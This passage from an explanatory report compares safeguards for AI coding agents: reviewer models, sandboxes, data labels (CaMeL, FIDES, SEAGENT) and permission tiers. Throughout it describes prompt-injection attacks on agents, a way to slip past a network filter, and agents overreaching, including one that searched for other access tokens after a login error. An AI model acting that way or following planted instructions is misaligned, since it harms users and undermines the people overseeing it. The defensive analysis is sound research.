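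The researchers also measured the reviewer's errors, at first with GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the researchers used artificial cases to test them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with the reviewer.

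The reviewer scored 96.1% on MonitoringBench, a harder benchmark of whole sessions. It got credit for each session in which it refused at least one action, even if it let a harmful action through.

### Why the figures aren't comparable

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of employees' tool calls | 0.9% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox |
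| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of artificial leaks | 0.7% of artificial prompt injections in three categories |

In this table, Codex's reviewer appears to miss fewer dangerous actions and block more harmless ones, but the two companies used different test cases. An artificial overeager action may be easier to recognise than a real one, which usually looks like sensible problem-solving. The leaks and the prompt injections were also different attacks.

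The false-alarm rates have different denominators. Codex runs most routine actions in its sandbox without review, so the remaining requests are probably harder to judge. Its reviewer refuses only 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. OpenAI also counted a request as acceptable if a user had approved it. Some of the 0.9% may therefore be dangerous requests that users approved carelessly and the reviewer was right to refuse. A fair comparison would run both reviewers on the same actions, with the same definition of danger.

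### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic arranged two outside tests, one with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and one commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

During a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the reviewer clearer rules about where data may go and more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

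Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence that the improvement was general. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. It also can't replace the 17% from March, which was measured on overeager actions. Anthropic didn't report whether the stricter reviewer blocked more harmless actions.

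Trajectory Labs tested whole agents against prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | 0% |
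| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results are weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Successful attacks on Codex fell much more, from about 137 to 42. But Codex's mode without a reviewer also has no sandbox, so the sandbox may account for part of the drop.

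Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only 72 different scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack could succeed. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. Anthropic says the results therefore mainly measure the underlying models.

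The Codex figure is also out of date. Trajectory Labs tested version 0.144.5, which was current on 17 July 2026. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before the results came out. According to *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026), the 5 August release brought "safer automatic-review defaults" for models with cyber capabilities. By 18 November, Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 0.170.0, with further changes to the reviewer's code.

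### No guarantee, and a wider release

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

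Auto mode has nevertheless become much more common. It began as a research preview for teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and in August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, it was the usual starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in VS Code.

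The reviewer's default model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also added many rules about credentials and private data and relaxed some other rules. For example, the March version blocked pushes to a repository's main branch by default, but the current one usually allows them. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it was due to review, Claude Code now denies the action.

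The refusal limit is now weaker for unattended runs. In March, Anthropic's system ended such a run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. It now blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so a run may keep making new attempts all night.

Anthropic notes that the published tests cover only Claude Code. A coding agent's mistakes can often be undone because version control keeps earlier copies of the files. An agent that sends email or changes someone's calendar has no such copies to restore. A reviewer tuned on shell commands may also judge those actions more or less accurately than the March figures indicate.

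## Sandboxes and data labels

Most of the designs so far check an agent's actions one at a time, but a single action often doesn't provide enough information to judge whether it is safe. A shell command can start a test program that starts other programs, which nobody approved. Actions that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together, such as reading a file of passwords and then posting a comment. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. People who take this view want limits that hold whatever the agent decides. Sandboxes limit what a running program can reach, and data labels limit where information may go.

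### How Codex's sandbox works

Codex has one setting for what its commands can reach and another for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes:

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Can read, but needs approval to edit | Need approval | Needs approval |
| Workspace-write | Can read, and can edit inside the project folder | Routine ones run at once | Off unless the user turns it on |
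| Full access | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

The approval setting also has three common values. Under "untrusted", Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a small trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't ask. "Never" is very strict in read-only mode, because the agent can only read files and nobody can grant it more access. In full-access mode, however, it removes the last check.

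The modes resemble tiers, since each allows more than the one before, but the operating system enforces them. Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS, and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The limits apply to each command that Codex runs and to every program that command starts. A table of roles works only if the host can detect that a line of code will delete something, whereas the operating system can refuse the write when the program attempts it, without interpreting the code.

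On the payments server, a sandbox could give the agent write access to the log folder only, with no network. The agent could then use the shell freely without risk of deleting the database or sending the logs to a stranger. It could still delete refund records inside the log folder, because the sandbox treats all files there alike.

Codex also keeps a few folders inside the project read-only, including the one that holds its settings, so that the agent can't give itself more permissions by editing those settings.

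According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate filter, which limits them to listed destinations. A rule can name one host or all the subdomains of a site, and a "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. The filter blocks private addresses by default, so a command can't easily reach other machines on the company's network.

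An attacker who controls a website's name could get past the filter by pointing the name to a harmless address during the check and to a private one afterwards. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises companies concerned about such attacks to add lower-level network controls.

The cloud version of Codex grants different access in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default.

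### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

These modes apply to a session, not a person, and a developer can normally switch between them with one command. They give people different levels of authority only if an administrator restricts the choice. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how the company restricts the choice for its own employees. A central file that staff can't override allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copy of the web instead of live pages. Commands can reach expected sites, can't reach blocked ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto-review handles requests to act outside the sandbox.

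Some harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes, can run outside the sandbox without approval. Logs record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network filter's decisions. When a security alert involves Codex, another AI agent reads these logs and prepares an analysis for the security team. OpenAI does not report how many harmful actions these settings have stopped.

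One of the commands that OpenAI exempts reads the logs of programs running on its servers. A log can contain text from outsiders, and neither the sandbox nor the command rule affects what the model does after reading that text. The exemption would make sense if the only danger were that the command might change something.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data reaches a tool. The label usually has a secrecy part, which records who may read the data, and a trust part, which records whether an outsider could have written or changed it. Dorothy Denning worked out the underlying mathematics in 1976.

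In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. When a program combines several inputs, its output takes the stricter level of each part:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …

public ⊔ secret = secret

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

An analyst can often work out which inputs affected which outputs in an ordinary program, but nobody can do this reliably for a language model. The cautious rule is therefore to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. For example, a summary of one public and one secret report is secret.

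Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, replace the secret level with a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read text based on both. Their system checks two rules before a tool runs:

1. An action with consequences may run only if the call is trusted.
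2. Data may leave only if all its recipients may read it: recipients ⊆ readers(data).

The second rule doesn't stop a planted instruction from influencing the agent, but it limits what the attacker can learn.

Suppose a stranger writes an instruction in the payments log for the agent to delete the audit folder. The log is secret because it concerns customers, and untrusted because visitors can write to it.

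| Step | Label of what the agent has read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer asks for more disk space | Public, trusted | – |
| The agent reads the log | Secret, untrusted | Allowed |
| The agent tries to delete the audit folder, as the stranger wants | Secret, untrusted | Refused under rule 1 |
| The agent tries to post the log on a public page | Secret, untrusted | Refused under both rules |
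| The agent tries to delete the old logs, as the engineer wants | Secret, untrusted | Refused under rule 1 |

The rules block the attack even if nobody notices it, but they also keep the agent from doing its task. A tool that labeled each field separately would solve part of the problem. The operating system supplies each folder's size and age, so the tool could mark those as trusted and only the log entries as untrusted. The agent could then choose a folder without reading any entries. Whoever writes the tool has to know where each field comes from, since a folder name might come from a customer.

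### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the whole task.
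2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. Where the program needs to understand some text, the second model reads it and returns a value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks this against the security policies before each tool call.

For the full disk, the program might list the folders, pick the largest one with logs over 30 days old, and ask to delete it. The stranger's sentence can't add a step, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the log. If the program contains a choice, such as stopping when the log mentions a failed backup, the sentence can still affect which branch runs.

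An attacker's text can also change a value used in a correct plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker added a different ID to the message, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy could refuse any ID from an untrusted message, but it would also refuse the daughter's.

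*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance when every agent in groups that share professional tasks used CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so the researchers first had to add an exact description of every tool's output.

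They also found that the guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a group. In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie. The database contains a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The first two agents treat the instruction as data. But the coordinator pastes the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request and adds the email to its plan.

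Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on 949 attacks per model, using a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
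| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multi-CaMeL lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies on values, so the test covers only attacks that change the plan, which the front door attack does not do.

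For GPT-5.5, the benchmark shows a drawback and no benefit. The researchers warn against concluding that the model is safe, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. That paper also loosens CaMeL's strictest rule by letting a model that has read untrusted text still call tools, but its labels determine which ones.

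### FIDES: hide only what would change the label

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time, so the model can react to what it finds. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of everything the model has read so far. It shows the model any field that wouldn't make that label stricter and replaces the rest with variable names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents. In the disk task, the model would see the folders' sizes but only a variable name in place of the log entries.

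If the model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a second model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it might query whether the log mentions a failed backup and accept only yes or no. A company can let the agent act on such an answer because a yes or no can't contain an instruction, although a stranger might still cause the answer to be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 of the planted attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with the checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out none with the checks on, so the checks provide the security, and the variables recover some of the work that the checks would block:

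| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 8 points is over the ordinary agent under the same checks. FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. With o1, a stronger model, the 8-point gain rose to 16. GPT-4o often confused the variables, but many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for example, asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that the rules treat as untrusted.

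The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result of zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. If an agent restarts a server only when a secret log contains a certain customer's name, anyone who notices the restart learns something about the log. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

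FIDES was not optimised for speed, and each question to the second model adds a turn. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such methods add substantial runtime overhead, which makes them less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists the limitations of FIDES. The most serious one for the payments server is that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the log reader, FIDES gives the stranger's sentence the same trust level as the engineer's request. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

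### SEAGENT: follow the path between tools

SEAGENT, from Ji and colleagues, labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. It draws a graph of each round of work, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. When the agent calls a tool, SEAGENT compares the path to that tool with a list of forbidden patterns. One pattern in the paper amounts to this:

refuse if tool A → … → tool B, where A returns unfiltered external data and B makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity

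The pattern covers indirect routes. In one case study, a malicious search agent can't unlock the front door, so it asks a trusted smart-lock agent to do it. SEAGENT detects the path from the unverified agent to the lock and blocks the request.

The payments server's log is on the company's own machine, so someone might reasonably label the log reader "local" instead of "external". The pattern above would then not apply, and SEAGENT allows any call that matches no pattern. The company would need a rule based on who can write the data rather than where the file is.

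In Ji and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAGENT. None succeeded against SEAGENT on another benchmark, InjecAgent, either. SEAGENT seems to reduce completed work only slightly, but they measured this on a different set of 214 tasks, API-Bank. There, SEAGENT called the right tools with the right arguments about as often as the unprotected agent. It wrongly refused none of the tasks that needed one or two tools, and 5.1% of those that needed more. FIDES's larger losses came from AgentDojo, where many tasks require the agent to act on outside text, so they aren't comparable with SEAGENT's.

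The 5.1% consists of only two refusals. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but also the protection, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The checks themselves took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. SEAGENT also clears the agent's context after each round, and a separate model retrieves what the next round needs. On short conversations, this memory component increased the time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and used about 35% more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. On longer conversations between several agents, it used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the baseline. The researchers did not apply labels or policies in the test on longer conversations, so it did not measure wrong refusals.

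### Labels that spread

The oldest objection to information-flow control is that labels only get stricter. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 20, returns untrusted data. That call and every later one then carry the untrusted label, which on average is (20 + 1) / (2 × 20), or 52.5%, of the calls. With several untrusted sources, the agent may soon be unable to do anything important.

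*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how sensitivity labels spread through groups of agents, using more than 9,000 artificial tasks. An agent that passes on a sensitive message becomes sensitive itself, so the spread depends on how the agents are connected. With five agents and four sensitive calls among 20, sending messages through a central coordinator labelled about 5 percentage points more calls as sensitive than direct links did. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the labelling. Spreading the work over more agents did too, but it gives a company more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

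Even the best arrangement left many calls with a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. Their simulation may overstate the harm because it counts labelled calls rather than failed tasks, and a rule may still allow a labelled call.

FIDES's yes-or-no answers are one form of declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests others. A label could record how much an output depends on a secret instead of only whether it does. A digital signature could show that documentation came from the tool's maker, which might justify more trust. Or a person could vouch for a particular piece of data. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a developer can turn each refusal into a request for human approval. The administrator of the payments server would then get a card whenever the agent tried to delete something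 after reading a log, so the labels would determine what goes into the queue.

### Upkeep

Sandboxes need maintenance too. On one recent version of Ubuntu Linux, Codex's sandbox may not start until someone installs an extra security profile. OpenAI also gives a command that disables the restriction blocking the sandbox across the whole machine, which is quicker but weakens other protections. Inside a container, a common way of packaging software, the sandbox may not work at all. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex with full access inside it. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

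Lists of permitted sites also go out of date, and a developer who is blocked too often may switch to full access. OpenAI, which forbids that mode for its own staff, uses the logs to see how often the network filter interrupts people. A company with a security team can manage this maintenance, but someone working alone has to do it too and can turn the sandbox off at any time.

### Browsers and desktops

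Data labels work best with tools whose calls have a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both rely on such tools, whereas a browser agent acts only through clicks and keystrokes.

One possible solution, ceLLMate, checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. The browser has to send a refund request no matter how the agent presses the refund button, so a rule can apply to that request. The method depends on the website's developers to supply information about what each kind of message does. Somebody also has to turn the user's request into rules about these messages, which Christodorescu and colleagues list as an open research problem.

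A desktop program that changes a local file may send no such message. A sandbox can still stop the program from writing outside a chosen folder. But if the agent is editing a spreadsheet of supplier payments that it is allowed to open, the sandbox can't distinguish a corrected amount from a fraudulent one.

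## Do roles stay separate when tools are open-ended?

A company that sorts people into permission tiers expects that someone in a lower tier can't do what it has reserved for a higher one. Critics argue that they can once the agent has a shell, a code interpreter or a browser, because one permitted tool can do what many forbidden ones do. Defenders reply that tiers fail only when a company gives its tools and accounts too much authority.

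### Permissions and reachable effects

A role's granted permissions are the tools and arguments on its list. Its reachable effects are everything that someone in the role could cause by using those tools in any order and any number of times, including through other credentials and other agents. No standard defines separation for agents in these terms, so the following is a working definition for this comparison. Two roles are separate if:

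reachable(lower role) ∩ reserved(higher role) = ∅

The reserved effects are those that require the higher role's authority. If the administrator approves deleting an old log folder, the commander hasn't crossed a boundary, because the administrator authorised that effect. But if the administrator approves a script that is supposed to compress logs, and the script also changes permissions, the commander has caused an effect that nobody approved.

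An auditor can read an agent's granted permissions from a table, but the effects the agent can cause also depend on its accounts, its network access and what other agents read. The case of the full disk on the payments server shows four ways permissions and effects can differ.

### A shell with more authority than the role

Suppose the company lets the agent analyse the logs with Python scripts that don't need approval, because approving every shell command at night is tedious. The scripts run under the agent's account, which has the rights to use all six tools.

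| Effect | Commander's permission for the named tool | What a Python script can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Delete files | Needs approval | Runs at once |
| Restart service | Needs approval | Runs at once |
| Change permissions | Refused under the company's ceiling | Runs at once |

The commander and administrator roles are no longer separate, even though nobody has changed the commander's permissions for deletion or restarts. With a tool like this, the account that runs the scripts sets the real limits. If that account could only read logs, the operating system would block a deletion however the code attempted it.

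Restricting an agent's account may not be enough if stronger credentials are within reach. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Any token an agent can find and use expands what it can do, whatever its role.

Many people have granted such broad permissions themselves. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code the agent gives them. Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

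Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 97% of those with a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of all active users had a very broad one. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. The figures show that people who want fewer interruptions often end up allowing almost any code to run. Most of these users are developers running an agent for themselves, so the figures don't measure how often a company's tiers fail.

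In Claude Code's auto mode, a command that matches an allow-rule skips the reviewer model, so a rule allowing all Python code would let the most dangerous commands run unreviewed. Auto mode therefore ignores rules that allow any shell command, any code in a common interpreter, or any script run through a package manager (a program that installs and manages other software). It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter.

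Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules can't be complete. Many ordinary programs can start other programs, so a rule that looks narrow may allow almost anything. Auto mode leaves the user's settings file unchanged, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Reading and sending

Suppose the company instead gives the commander a role with no tools that change the server. The agent may read logs, query the customer database and fetch web pages to look up error messages. Fetching a page also sends a request to an outside server, and the agent chooses what the request contains. An agent in this role can therefore send customer data out of the company, even though all its tools seem to be for reading. The company would probably reserve that ability for an administrator.

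Permission to read can also lead to more authority. *SoK* (2025), a study of the mismatch between trust and authorization in agents, gives the example of an agent that could use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Those links may give a role that can only read a mailbox access to other accounts.

A company can stop an agent from leaking customer data by limiting the addresses it may contact or by forbidding certain combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that remembers what an agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, the agent may read confidential data or send messages outside the company in a session, but not both.

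Muruaga's test program waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call directly, so the test did not depend on the model following injected instructions. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, 75% to 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without the system, depending on the kind of work, and none succeeded with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

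It did less well against other attacks. Checking each action against the declared task reduced successful destruction from 38.6% to 4.0% and successful data manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. This difference makes sense because stealing data usually takes two steps, whereas destroying it may take only one permitted action on the wrong object. Muruaga tested his own system, and its guarantee about combinations holds only if someone has listed every combination that should be forbidden.

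### Eighty small deletions

Suppose the company shortens the queue by letting the agent delete up to 500 MB at a time without an administrator's approval. The refund records take up 40 GB, so the agent can remove all of them in 80 permitted deletions. At six calls a minute, this takes a little over 13 minutes.

A limit on the total amount deleted would help. If the agent may delete only 2 GB a day without approval, it has to stop after four deletions. But it could still delete all the records in 20 days, and ten agents with separate limits could do it in two. The company therefore needs a single limit shared by all its agents, and someone has to check the log before the losses add up. Muruaga's guarantees wouldn't cover the 20-day case, because he assumes that an attacker can't continue from one session to the next.

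In their review of 89 sources on authorization for agents, Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps, which are limits on accumulated actions and enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool. They are particularly concerned about accumulated information. For example, an assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Database researchers have long known of a similar problem, in which someone works out a protected fact from several harmless queries.

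Limiting what an agent infers is much harder than limiting what it deletes. A program can add up the gigabytes deleted, but nobody can easily measure how much an agent has inferred, and combining information is often the reason for using one. Surapani and colleagues suggest query budgets, labels that follow the data, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but they describe these as directions for research.

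### An observer whose notes become instructions

The observer on the payments server may read the agent's past conversations but can't make it call any tools. Suppose the auditor uses a separate agent to summarise these conversations and add notes to a shared incident file. In one note, this agent suggests that an old folder of refund records is no longer needed. The commander's agent reads the file while it looks for disk space, takes the note as an instruction and requests the folder's deletion.

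The observer has now caused a deletion request, which only commanders may make. The administrator's role stays separate as long as the deletion still needs approval. If the commander's agent can also run any Python script without approval, the observer's note could lead to the deletion itself. This can happen without the auditor intending it, and an attacker could produce the same note by planting text in the conversations.

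In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) offers a way to find such routes. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. He keeps only arrows whose possible impact reaches a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

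In Parisel's graph, a message link runs in both directions. If the commander's agent asks the observer's agent for a summary, an organisation chart would show only the request, but the graph also includes the reply, which may influence what the commander's agent does next.

The method is deliberately cautious. An arrow means that influence is possible, not that one agent can command the other. Parisel illustrates the theory with an example but doesn't test it on a working system. If most of a company's agents read the same incident file, a low threshold could produce so many arrows that the graph would be of little use. The company could instead label the auditor's notes so that no agent may act on them, but then no agent could act when an auditor reports a real fault.

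### Can anyone check in advance?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can correctly determine, for every possible permission system, whether a lower tier can ever gain a right reserved for a higher one. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

The model is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands can add or remove rights, users and objects, and may first check that certain rights are present. A right "leaks" if a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it before. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak.

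*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a small example. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. People can create and destroy users and files, transfer ownership, and grant the right to read. But to grant that right, a user has to own the file and already have the right to read it. So nobody can ever get the right, and the system is safe for "read". It isn't safe for "own", because Alice can create a new file and will then own it.

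For the general proof, Harrison and colleagues built permission systems that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. A chain of users represents the machine's memory, one user per cell, and each user's rights represent the symbol in that cell. Each command performs one step of the computation, and a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine for every permission system whether a right will leak.

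The answer changes if the designer restricts the system. Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm can always decide the question if each command makes only one change to the table. They called such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later found that part of the proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights, but they supplied a correct proof. An algorithm can also decide the question if no command creates users or objects, though it would probably take exponential time.

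More useful designs also exist. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook. Sandhu (1991) showed that several well-known models, including one for multiple levels of secrecy, belong to a class that an algorithm can check efficiently.

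The 1976 result rules out a method that works for every system, but it doesn't show that any particular deployment is unsafe, and a company only has to check its own. Harrison and colleagues compare this with grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular grammar isn't. A leak can also be harmless, as Alice's new file shows. If nobody can change the permissions on the payments server during the night, you can find out whether the commander has the right to delete files by looking at the table.

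The harder question on the payments server is what a permitted script will do. Harrison and colleagues left general computation out of their model so that it would track only who holds which rights. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that can run any program. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

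Real computers have limited memory and time, so an algorithm could in principle answer the question for a real agent. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is still too hard in general to compute in practice. A filter that inspects each program before it runs will therefore miss some dangerous programs or refuse some harmless ones.

Their argument about prediction is convincing, but a company can often limit the harm without predicting what a script will do. If the script's account lacks permission to delete refund records, the company doesn't need to know whether the script will try. For an open-ended tool, it is much easier to check what the account can reach than what the code will do.

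### Passing work to a sub-agent

Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents can be safe on their own but unsafe together. One reason is that an instruction can appear to have more authority after an agent passes it on.

Suppose the engineer asks only why the disk is full, and the agent tells a sub-agent to delete the old logs. In Claude Code, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's session. A reviewer model that saw only that session would treat the deletion as the user's request. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task against the engineer's own words before the parent hands it over.

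The reviewer checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, because planted text may have misled the sub-agent while it worked. This second check covers everything the sub-agent did. If the reviewer finds a problem, it still passes on the results but adds a warning for the parent agent.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissions. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can identify the caller but cannot trace the request back to a stranger's email.

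The usual remedy is to reduce the authority at each step. In Muruaga's system, a program outside the model calculates what a sub-agent receives. It keeps only the resources, actions and kinds of data that both the parent's permissions and the sub-agent's role allow. It also combines their lists of forbidden combinations, so a sub-agent can't escape a restriction on its parent. For a sub-agent that reads logs, the result might be:

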